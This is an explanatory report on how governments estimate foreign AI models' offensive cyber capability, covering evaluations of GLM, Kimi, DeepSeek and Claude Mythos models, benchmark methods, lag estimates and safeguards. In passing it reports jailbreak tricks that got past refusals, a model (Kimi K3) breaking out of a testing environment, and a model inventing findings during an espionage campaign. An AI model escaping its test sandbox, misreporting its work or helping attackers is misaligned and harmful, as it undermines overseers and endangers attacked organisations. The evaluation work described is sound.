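# How Governments Estimate the Offensive Cyber Capability of Foreign AI from Public Evidence

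## What is being estimated, by whom and for what purpose

An AI model's offensive cyber capability is how well it can find flaws in software, exploit them and carry out the steps of a network attack. Governments try to estimate this for models built in other countries because a capable model lets its users attack more targets with fewer skilled people. Intelligence services also use secret sources, but most of the evidence that anyone can check is public: downloadable models, test scores, reports of real attacks, facts about chips, and statements by companies and officials. Most published assessments are Western assessments of Chinese models.

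Kimi K3 is a typical case. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to make it downloadable by 27 July. On 23 July, before the download was available, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology) published a joint test. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found K3 much worse at hacking than the leading American models but better than GLM-5.2, the best downloadable model of the previous month. K3's safeguards, meaning the training, filters and access rules meant to stop a model from helping attackers, did not prevent it from attempting attacks. The two institutes called their work preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited them to some of their usual tests, and they based its overall score on 41 tasks, all about a single piece of software.

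An official who read that assessment knew roughly what K3 could do, but not whether Moonshot had a stronger model in-house, what a Chinese state hacking unit could do with K3, or when a Chinese model would match the best American ones. Public debate often treats these questions as one, although the evidence for each is quite different.

### Four quantities that people confuse

The capability of a released model is the easiest to measure, because testers can run the model themselves. How freely they can do this depends on how it was released. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model (its "weights", the numbers that determine its behaviour). Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, if at all. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the leading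 American companies have largely kept their most powerful models closed, while Chinese developers have embraced open weights. Western testers can therefore usually obtain the Chinese models they worry about, while Chinese testers have less access to the leading American models.

Even a careful test gives a result closer to a lower bound on a model's capability than to an upper bound. The result depends on the harness (the software around the model, which provides its tools, instructions and loop of actions), the token budget (how much text the model may read and write in one attempt, counted in fragments of words) and elicitation (the testers' effort to get the model's best performance). UK AISI acknowledged in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because its staff did not tune the tests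 to each one. An attacker who has a model's weights can spend as long as they like tuning a setup to it.

Nobody outside a developer can run its best unreleased model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety and security controls. During those two weeks, Z.ai had full use of the model, but foreign governments could not download it. If a company never announces a model, there is no announcement to show outsiders that it exists. Any statement about the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence at a given date, therefore has to specify whether it includes restricted and unreleased models.

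The capability of a state's hackers can differ from that of its country's AI models, because the hackers can also use foreign models. In September 2025 the American developer Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had built their own framework around Anthropic's commercial coding agent. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but invented enough of its findings that people had to check them. Testing every Chinese model on the market would not have revealed this capability. What hackers can do with a model also depends on their skill. Lawfare observed in July 2026 that attackers can't simply ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign, but that expert users already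 find flaws and work through attacks faster with one.

Official statements move easily between describing models and describing states. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that China "highly likely has the intent and is best positioned" to use AI against critical infrastructure. That is a judgement about a state, and no score for Kimi or GLM would confirm or refute it. The Standard's *Beijing says UK cybersecurity report 'smears' China* reported that China's foreign ministry objected to "speculative language" and an absence of evidence. Although the complaint is self-interested, it reflects a real difference, because other laboratories can repeat a test of a downloadable model but not an intelligence judgement.

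The last quantity is the date when a model, a company or a state will reach a given level. Any such date is a forecast, subject to every uncertainty above. UK AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, and found in early 2026 that it was doubling every few months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* cautions, however, that the trend does not show when AI will reach a particular threshold. The same limit applies to the lag, the time between the release of a leading model and the release of a foreign model that performs about as well. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier, but added that this did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the frontier's most recent jump.

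### How analysts state a level

Any of these estimates needs a scale. Analysts use at least five, and they don't convert neatly into one another.

One scale is human experience. UK AISI gives models capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained security puzzles that end when the solver recovers a hidden string, and grades each by how experienced a person would usually have to be to solve it. Of the 70 tasks it uses for comparisons over time, 18 are for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices with one to three years in the field, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years and 8 for experts with more than ten. A variant grades tasks by how long they take a human expert. UK AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Both versions are intuitive but mislead a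 little, since models fail at some things that people do quickly and easily do others that people find hard. Both also lack enough difficult tasks to measure the strongest models. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and by May 2026 the best model solved all six every time.

Another scale follows the making of a single exploit. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that weakens its security, and an exploit is a working program that takes advantage of it. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the model a known vulnerability in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and records how far up a ladder it climbs:

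- making the faulty code run, and then making the program crash;
- reading and writing the program's memory at places of the attacker's choosing;
- taking control of which instructions the program carries out next;
- arbitrary code execution, the most severe result, where the attacker can run any program on the target.

There is a large gap between causing a crash and achieving arbitrary code execution, and an average score can hide it. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on this benchmark without ever reaching the highest level. Because the test supplies the flaw, a high score also does not show how well a model can find flaws itself.

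Completing a simulated attack is a broader achievement. Testers build a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must complete a chain of attack steps. UK AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines, and its 32 steps would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network. Testers report the average number of steps completed or the number of full completions, and the two can give different impressions. K3 typically stalled around step 17, but it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. That single success may matter more to an attacker who can retry at will. UK AISI estimated that a full-length attempt with GLM-5.2 costs about $46. On a real network, though, failed attempts can set off alarms, and the range does not penalize the model for this.

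Officials and journalists often prefer to describe a model's capability as parity with a named model, as in "Mythos-level". This is easy to communicate but meaningful only for a stated kind of task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on cyber tasks, but to OpenAI's older GPT-5.2 (December 2025) on overall capability. UK AISI also found it comparable to Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but on cyber ranges it got only as far as Opus 4.5 (November 2025).

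Finally, some companies define thresholds for their own models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, has two for cyber. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. One way a model can be "Critical" is by being able to find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help. Because these definitions describe real-world consequences, they cover what governments care about but are hard to apply from outside. An analyst judging whether a Chinese model is "High" has far less access to it than OpenAI has to its own models.

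### Claude Mythos Preview as the yardstick

Since April 2026, much of the debate has been about how foreign models compare with one American model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on 7 April. The company restricted it to roughly 50 companies, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported, and blocked access for China. UK AISI was among the few outsiders who could test it.

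UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved expert-level tasks 73 per cent of the time. No model had completed any of these tasks before April 2025. It was the first model to finish the 32-step range "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so the failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial systems. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. "Mythos-level" could therefore refer to either of two versions with noticeably different results.

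Neither range had active defenders, and UK AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The institute could not tell whether the model could also attack well-defended systems. Sceptics also doubted that Mythos Preview was more capable than its competitors. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on various cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. UK AISI's figures partly support the sceptics, since GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview.

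Mythos-level capability has also quickly fallen behind the frontier. By December 2026 UK AISI had built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. A foreign model that reaches Mythos-level now has only matched the best models of spring 2026, though that is still alarming for a poorly defended company.

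### Who makes the estimates, and what they can see

CAISI and UK AISI get their evidence by running models. They test Chinese open-weight models and leading American closed models, the latter with safeguards switched off, so they can compare both on one scale. They have no comparable access to the models Chinese companies keep in-house. In *Red Lines*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) counted three published US assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, each weeks or months late. Later assessments came faster. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came three weeks after the model's release, and the joint test of Kimi K3 came one week after its release. Remler wants public assessments within 72 hours and a classified testing programme at the Department of Energy. Japan's AI Safety Institute also published a test of GLM-5.3 on 30 October 2026,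 which found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The NCSC belongs to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Its analysts combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources, according to NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. That mix lets them judge intentions and operations, which benchmarks don't measure. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is a civilian agency that protects the federal government's networks and receives the incident reports that German law requires from operators of critical infrastructure. Its access to the strongest American models is less certain, because in May 2026 Anthropic was apparently keeping Mythos Preview from the EU as well as from China. If that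 included BSI, the agency had to rely on outside tests of the model used as the standard for comparison.

Intelligence agencies may learn about unreleased models and state hacking units through intercepted communications and human sources. They publish little of what they learn, usually only their conclusions. Legislative committees, such as the US House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, have no testing laboratories, but they can call executives to testify, request documents and hear classified briefings. Their reports sometimes disclose facts that companies would not have volunteered.

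Chinese analysts face the same problem with Western models, and they have less to test. When a government publishes tests of its own country's models, however, it also informs its rivals. In November 2026 the state-run newspaper Global Times answered the NCSC's warning by citing UK AISI's findings about American models and a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency deploy Mythos for offensive operations. A Chinese security executive interviewed by the newspaper relied largely on Western disclosures to conclude that Western countries were the ones turning AI into a weapon.

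### What depends on the answer

Defenders need the estimate to know how long they have to fix software flaws. Once a closed model can find and exploit flaws that nobody has fixed, they have until an openly available model can do the same, an interval UK AISI calls preparation time. Anthropic tried to use this time by giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Finding flaws only helps if someone repairs them before the interval ends, so a three-month error in estimating it matters a good deal to whoever runs a hospital network.

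Export controls rest on a different comparison, between American models and those of adversaries. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Allies lose access immediately under a restriction like this. How much it limits adversaries depends on how good their own models are, including any unreleased ones, and on whether their hackers can get at American models anyway.

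Estimates used for rules on releasing models must come early. A developer can tighten the safeguards on a closed model, ban users or withdraw the model, but permanently loses those options once the weights are public. An assessment that arrives a month later can inform defenders but can't affect the release. The Kimi K3 test was published four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, which left very little time to act on it.

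These uses call for different estimates. Remler argues that governments should measure what Chinese models can do in absolute terms, because a model that can run an autonomous attack endangers the United States whether or not an American model is better. He says rankings make officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. He is right about release rules, because the danger there comes from the capability itself. But defenders racing to patch vulnerabilities still need an estimate of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones to know how much time they have.

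## Government tests of foreign models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a foreign government can test the model on its own computers without the developer's help or knowledge. American, British and Japanese institutes have published such tests of Chinese models, and their scores are the strongest public evidence of what those models can do. But the scores depend on many choices testers make before the model attempts any task. Following one test from start to finish is the easiest way to see these choices.

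### One test, step by step

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, so officials could have had the results three weeks after the model's release and everyone else a month after.

CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's paid service or another host. It warned that tests run through those services might give different results, especially on safeguards. A host can add filters or change the version it serves without notice. Running the model privately also keeps the test questions out of the developer's logs.

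CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai itself seems to serve that version to its users. It stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of the full version's 16, which roughly halves the memory needed but may reduce the model's ability. For the other settings, CAISI followed Z.ai's recommendations, including maximum thinking time and a setting that preserves the model's internal reasoning. A Japanese test three months later showed that preserving this reasoning can make a large difference.

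To check for mistakes in the set-up, CAISI tried to reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores. It succeeded on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. This was good evidence that the model was running properly and that the compression had done little damage. But both tests are written exams, and a set-up that works for them could still fail when the model has to use tools over hundreds of steps, as in a hacking test.

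Next came the harness. CAISI used a simple one from Inspect, a testing package from UK AISI, in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and starts again. It capped each hacking puzzle at one million "weighted" tokens, which it counted as follows:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose a model writes 400,000 tokens and takes in 500,000 tokens of new material. Because it rereads its history at every step, its total input might come to 20 million tokens. After weighting, the output would count as 400,000, the new material as 115,000 and the total input as 400,000. The sum is 915,000, just inside the limit. Without the low weight on total input, rereading alone would exceed the limit many times over.

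Finally, CAISI ran the tasks and scored them. Hacking tests are easier to score than most because software can check, without human judgment, whether the model has recovered the hidden string or whether its exploit works.

### The tests themselves

Four tests supply most of the published results.

| Test | What the model must do | Size | Limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (CAISI) | Solve difficult capture-the-flag puzzles | 285 puzzles | 1 million weighted tokens |
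| ExploitBench (Carnegie Mellon) | Turn a known browser flaw into the most powerful exploit it can | 41 flaws, 16 capability flags for each | 300 messages |
| Narrow tasks (UK AISI) | Solve puzzles at four levels of human experience | 70 tasks, five attempts at each | 2.5 million tokens |
| The Last Ones (UK AISI) | Work through a simulated company network from an initial foothold | 32 steps, about 20 machines, about 20 expert hours | 100 million tokens |

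CAISI built CTF-Archive-Diamond from the hardest material on a cybersecurity platform that Arizona State University developed. The benchmark is public. A model gets credit for a puzzle only if it solves the puzzle completely.

For each flaw in Chrome's V8 engine, ExploitBench gives the model a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that repairs it. The patch helps considerably because it shows which code was wrong. Real attackers also study security updates to attack people who have not installed them. ExploitBench gives partial credit through 16 flags that mark the stages on the way to arbitrary code execution, and CAISI reports the share of all available flags that the model captured.

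UK AISI's narrow tasks cover a wider range of skills, including finding flaws, reverse-engineering compiled programs, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. The 70 tasks, drawn from a full set of 96, test these skills one at a time. "The Last Ones", whose network is divided into four subnets, tests whether a model can combine them. When a model stalls there, the institute cannot tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

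### Results, September 2025 to October 2026

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" than DeepSeek V3.1, the best of the three. That phrase could mean 20 percentage points more or a fifth more. The release also included a political message, quoting the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates".

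The next DeepSeek model did not close the gap. In a CAISI report of May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32 per cent on CTF-Archive-Diamond, compared with 71 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 46 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller and cheaper models, also scored 32 per cent. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, which guards against selective reporting. But DeepSeek's cyber score is less certain than the others, because CAISI ran the model on only some of the puzzles and estimated its results on the rest with item response theory, a statistical method that infers test-takers' ability and question difficulty together. CTF-Archive-Diamond was also the only cyber benchmark among the nine in the evaluation, so the report's headline lag of about eight months reflects general ability much more than hacking ability.

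The July assessment of GLM-5.2 had two cyber benchmarks and showed error margins for both:

| Model | ExploitBench (%) | CTF-Archive-Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber when it came out, but well below the best closed American models. The size of the gap depends on the benchmark and on which American model is compared. On the puzzles, GLM-5.2 scored nine points below Opus 4.8 and 31 below GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had the highest score on the puzzles, while Mythos Preview led on exploits.

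The margins in the table are standard errors, and a 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score. On the puzzles, this puts GLM-5.2 between roughly 34 and 45 per cent and Opus 4.8 between roughly 43 and 54, so the two overlap slightly. The ExploitBench margins are much narrower, and probably too narrow. They match what the standard formula gives if every flag on every flaw in three separate runs counts as an independent trial, which suggests that CAISI calculated them this way, though it does not state its formula. The flags are not independent, because a model that can't crash the program has little chance of taking it over. GLM-5.2's score could easily move by more than a point or two on a new set of 41 browser flaws, but the gap between it and Mythos Preview is still far too large to be noise.

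UK AISI tested the same model in the same month. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks at all four levels of difficulty, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5. On the range "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leader in cyber even when it was new. Both Chinese models were far behind the best closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, which nearly completed the whole range, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

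DeepSeek's model was, however, much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help only if some got further than the model's average, rather than all stalling at the same step.

Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, making it the first open-weight model in these tests to do so. Four closed models already on public release had completed the range before, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. One success is compatible with a true rate anywhere between less than 1 per cent and about 45 per cent, and six successes with a rate between 26 and 88 per cent. The average number of steps is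 steadier evidence. UK AISI / CAISI reported on 23 July that K3 averaged 17 steps, clearly behind the leading American models at 28.5 but ahead of GLM-5.2 at 11.

The gap was wider still on exploits. K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, above GLM-5.2's 24.4 but far below the leading American models' average of 76.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Those American models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 on none. The American average is far above the 57.2 per cent that Mythos Preview scored in CAISI's assessment two weeks earlier. Since GLM-5.2's score rose by only three points between the two tests, newer American models probably explain most of the difference. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that K3 also broke out of a UK AISI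 testing environment, although it did not try to breach other companies' websites.

CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, on 17 September, as Fasano and colleagues noted. According to The Straits Times, CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyber so far and put it around four months behind the leading American systems. The result made K3's failure to achieve code execution look temporary.

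The Japanese test of 30 October also used ExploitBench. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports that GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points out of 16 (52 per cent), against 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 reached the top tier, which means control over the program's next instruction or better, on 8 of the 41 flaws, including arbitrary code execution on 7. GLM-5.2 reached the top tier on none and Opus 4.8 on one. An open-weight model released in August was therefore producing finished exploits, which neither K3 nor GLM-5.2 had produced in July. The whole run took about 74 hours of computing and cost about $679 at list prices, or roughly $85 for each top-tier result.

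On 2 October, the Japanese institute published a comparison of GLM-5.2 with two Anthropic models and found that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. GLM-5.3 had already been available for weeks. The finding was accurate for GLM-5.2 but out of date for open-weight models in general, and the institute soon had to revise it.

### Why a model can usually do more than its score shows

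Testers treat a model's score as a lower bound on its capability. A working exploit shows that the model can build one, but a failure may be due to the model or the test, and the score alone doesn't show which.

The Japanese institute nearly published a large underestimate of GLM-5.3's capability. According to 日本時事新聞, the model at first averaged only 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor. The testers were suspicious and read the logs. On 32 of the 41 tasks, the model had never called the tool that scores an exploit, so it would have scored zero even with a working exploit. The logs also contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4 per cent of its turns. The testers changed three settings, which controlled whether the harness sent the model's earlier reasoning back at each turn, whether it kept the reasoning it received as part of the context, and whether it explicitly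 switched on the reasoning mode. Calls to the scoring tool rose from 19 to 181, and the average score rose almost fourteenfold. Because the institute changed all three settings at once, it does not know how much each one contributed.

The testers caught this fault because the newer model scored a fifth of what its predecessor did, which was absurd. Less extreme faults are harder to notice. The same corrections raised GLM-5.2's score from 2.80 to 3.37, a gain of 20%, but the lower figure had not looked wrong to anyone when it appeared in the institute's report of 2 October. CAISI's check against the developer's exam scores might also have missed such a problem, because each exam question takes a single answer and this fault arose between turns.

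Collected in one place, the ExploitBench scores show how far results for the same model can vary between set-ups:

| Test | GLM-5.2 (%) | GLM-5.3 (%) | Opus 4.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US test, 8 July | 21.4 | – | 38.1 |
| Joint US–UK test, 23 July | 24.4 | – | – |
| Japanese test, first settings | 17.5 | 3.8 | 32.6 |
| Japanese test, corrected settings | 21.0 | 52.1 | – |
| US test, September, best of three attempts | – | about 61 | – |

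Apart from the faulty run, the differences are modest, and the three governments agree on the order of the models. However, a five-point difference between two models in two different reports means very little. The American figure for GLM-5.3, reported by the Japanese institute as 61 per cent, is higher than the Japanese figure at least partly because CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each flaw, while the Japanese testers made only one. The 61 per cent does not show that GLM-5.3 had overtaken Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2 per cent in July, unless both scores used the same counting rule.

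Even a correct set-up leaves room for improvement. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on mathematics when testers left out a short instruction, recommended by Z.ai, that only tells the model how to format its answer. Nobody has published a comparable figure for hacking tasks, where testers can adjust far more in their choice of tools and instructions. UK AISI believes it underestimates capability only slightly. That may be right for an ordinary user, but no public test has measured how much a well-funded hacking unit could gain from months of work with one model.

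Limited budgets also lower scores. UK AISI repeated its comparison with the full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, twenty times the usual allowance, and the Chinese models still matched the same American ones. The ranking therefore does not seem to depend on the budget, although the absolute scores may. It also matters whether the budget is set in tokens or dollars. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 used more tokens than either of the other models to reach the first rung of the exploit ladder, about 11 million on average, but this cost only $3.70, against $7.26 for Opus 4.8, so a token limit would have penalised GLM-5.3 and a dollar limit would have favoured it. Attackers care about the dollar cost, and can spend money on retries. If K3's true success rate on "The Last Ones" is one in ten, ten attempts give about a 65 per cent chance of at least one full completion.

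Refusals could lower a model's score, since it gets no credit for a task it declines, but so far they have hardly mattered for Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks, mostly those that involved reverse engineering, and the testers got past this by asking again. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI sent it, but never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which look like ordinary security research. CAISI tested only versions with their built-in safeguards in place. Anyone who holds the weights can remove these safeguards, so if a future model refuses often, testing the developer's released version will understate what attackers can get from it.

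Testers' access to a model also limits what they can measure. The hosting limits on the Kimi K3 test gave that model's overall cyber score a wider margin of error than any other model's. UK AISI said it would test K3 on the same basis as the others once the weights were released. Testers may get weights less often in future. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba unveiled the latest model in its flagship Qwen series without releasing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before release. A score for one of those models is still a lower bound on what the company can build, but it may be far below the company's actual capability.

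### Why a high score may not carry over to a real attack

The discussion so far concerns how well a model could do on the tests, which tend to overstate how well it would do against a real target.

The cyber range "The Last Ones" has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI / CAISI noted in the K3 assessment that it also has no defensive software, such as programs that automatically block known attack tools. At a real company, staff may notice an intruder, cut off the machine and change the passwords, forcing the attacker to start again with less access. A model that succeeds by sheer persistence may therefore score as well as one that avoids setting off alarms, although only the second would last long on a monitored network.

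The range's designers also built in a path that can be completed, in which each of the 32 steps can be done and leads to the next. An attacker in a real network does not know whether a route exists, and much of a human expert's skill lies in deciding when to give up on one. The range also does not test how a model would get into the network in the first place.

The results are still realistic for some targets, since many small organisations have no security staff, run old software and have nobody reading the alerts. The two institutes limited their conclusion about K3 to targets of this kind, as UK AISI had done with Mythos Preview. Extending it to a bank or a ministry would require a test on a range with defenders, and no government has published such a test of a Chinese model.

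The Japanese institute described several limitations of ExploitBench alongside its GLM-5.3 scores, 日本時事新聞 reports. The test runs V8 on its own, whereas a real browser runs it inside a sandbox, a protective layer that an attacker who controls V8 must still escape to reach the rest of the computer. Arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench is therefore one step in a browser attack, though a difficult one. The flaws are also already known, so the model's training data may include analyses, fixes or even finished exploits for them. The institute could not tell whether GLM-5.3 had worked out its exploits or partly reproduced them from such material. It also could not tell from the scores alone which flaw an exploit had used, because the scoring tool checks what the submitted program achieves and not how.

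ExploitBench measures roughly the skill needed to attack people who have not installed last month's update. For that purpose, it matters little whether the model worked out the attack or remembered it. ExploitBench does not test whether a model can find the unfixed flaws an attacker needs to break into fully updated systems.

The tendencies to understate and to overstate apply to different claims, so they do not cancel out. GLM-5.3 can probably build exploits for more than 7 of the 41 flaws if someone works hard to get the best from it. But it would probably fail against many real targets with the same flaws, because those targets have other defences. Both problems affect comparisons between models less, as long as one team tests all the models in the same way, because every model then faces the same empty network and isolated V8 engine.

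### American models without their filters

CAISI tested the capabilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their system-level safeguards, which are protections that a company runs around a model, such as separate programs that scan requests and block dangerous ones. The models kept the training that teaches them to refuse. The American models in the joint test of K3 had the same setup. The Chinese models had no system-level safeguards to switch off, because downloaded weights do not come with any.

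Testing the American models with their filters off is the right way to find out which country's developers have built the more capable model, because with the filters on, a low American score might only mean that the filters had worked. But the resulting gap is larger than the gap between the models an ordinary criminal could use. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent on ExploitBench in versions that the companies share with government testers and perhaps a few trusted partners. The public gets the same models with filters that are meant to stop this kind of work. K3 scored 32 per cent in a version that anyone with enough hardware can run.

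Tests of safeguards support the same conclusion, although the evidence is older. NIST reported that in the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. GLM-5.2 was considerably harder to trick than DeepSeek's model, but it still helped with every exploit task it received. A government worried about what a rival state has built should look at scores measured with the filters off. If it is worried about criminals, it should compare what the American models will do with their filters on to what the best open-weight model will do for anyone.

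## How test scores are turned into months behind

Test scores are percentages, but officials usually ask how many months a foreign model is behind the best ones. UK AISI finds an older closed model that scored about the same and counts the months between the two releases. CAISI gives each model a single ability score and compares it with the trend line of leading American models. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, UK AISI's method gave a lag of five months on short hacking tasks, and CAISI's gave eight months across five subjects. The two estimates are compatible because they measure different things.

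### Matching a model to an older one

For GLM-5.2, UK AISI averaged the model's success rate over its 70 narrow tasks and looked for leading closed models with a similar average. It found two, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so its lag was four months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed like Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, so its lag was five months.

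Anyone can follow this method, and it measures hacking separately from mathematics and other skills. The hard part is deciding when two models are similar enough to match. UK AISI gives no numerical rule for this, and the choice of rule can change the estimated lag a good deal. The research group Epoch AI (2026) combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability, and found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch simulates many versions of the scores and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of them. If Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag would grow to six months, according to its method note, *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*.

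Epoch AI scored Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, at 151.6 on its index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). K2.6 is eight months behind if it is matched with GPT-5, which it narrowly beats, and five months behind if it is matched with Gemini 3 Pro, which narrowly beats it.

UK AISI applied the same method to "The Last Ones", its simulated company network, and got longer lags. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was about seven months older and was already behind the leading models when it came out. The leading models must therefore have passed V4 Pro's level on this test at least seven months before V4 Pro came out. UK AISI's headline figure of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2's lag on this test but understates V4 Pro's. UK AISI treats results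 from cyber ranges like this one as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

A lag of this kind can be measured only after an open-weight model has caught up. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment explains the point in *how far behind are open models* (2026), which uses a related method. He measures the time between a closed model first reaching a certain benchmark score and an open-weight model reaching the same score. OpenAI's o1-preview came out in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 reached several of the same scores in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. That figure doesn't show how long open-weight developers would need to match the best closed models of January 2025. Defenders mostly want to know how long it will be before today's best closed model has an open-weight equal, and this method can't tell them.

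### CAISI's ability scale

CAISI adapted its method from the statistics of school exams. If some students sit harder papers than others, their raw percentages are not comparable. Item response theory (IRT) gets round this by estimating the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. A question that only strong students answer must be hard, and a student who answers hard questions must be strong. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions, and uses the simplest version of the theory, which has one parameter for each task:

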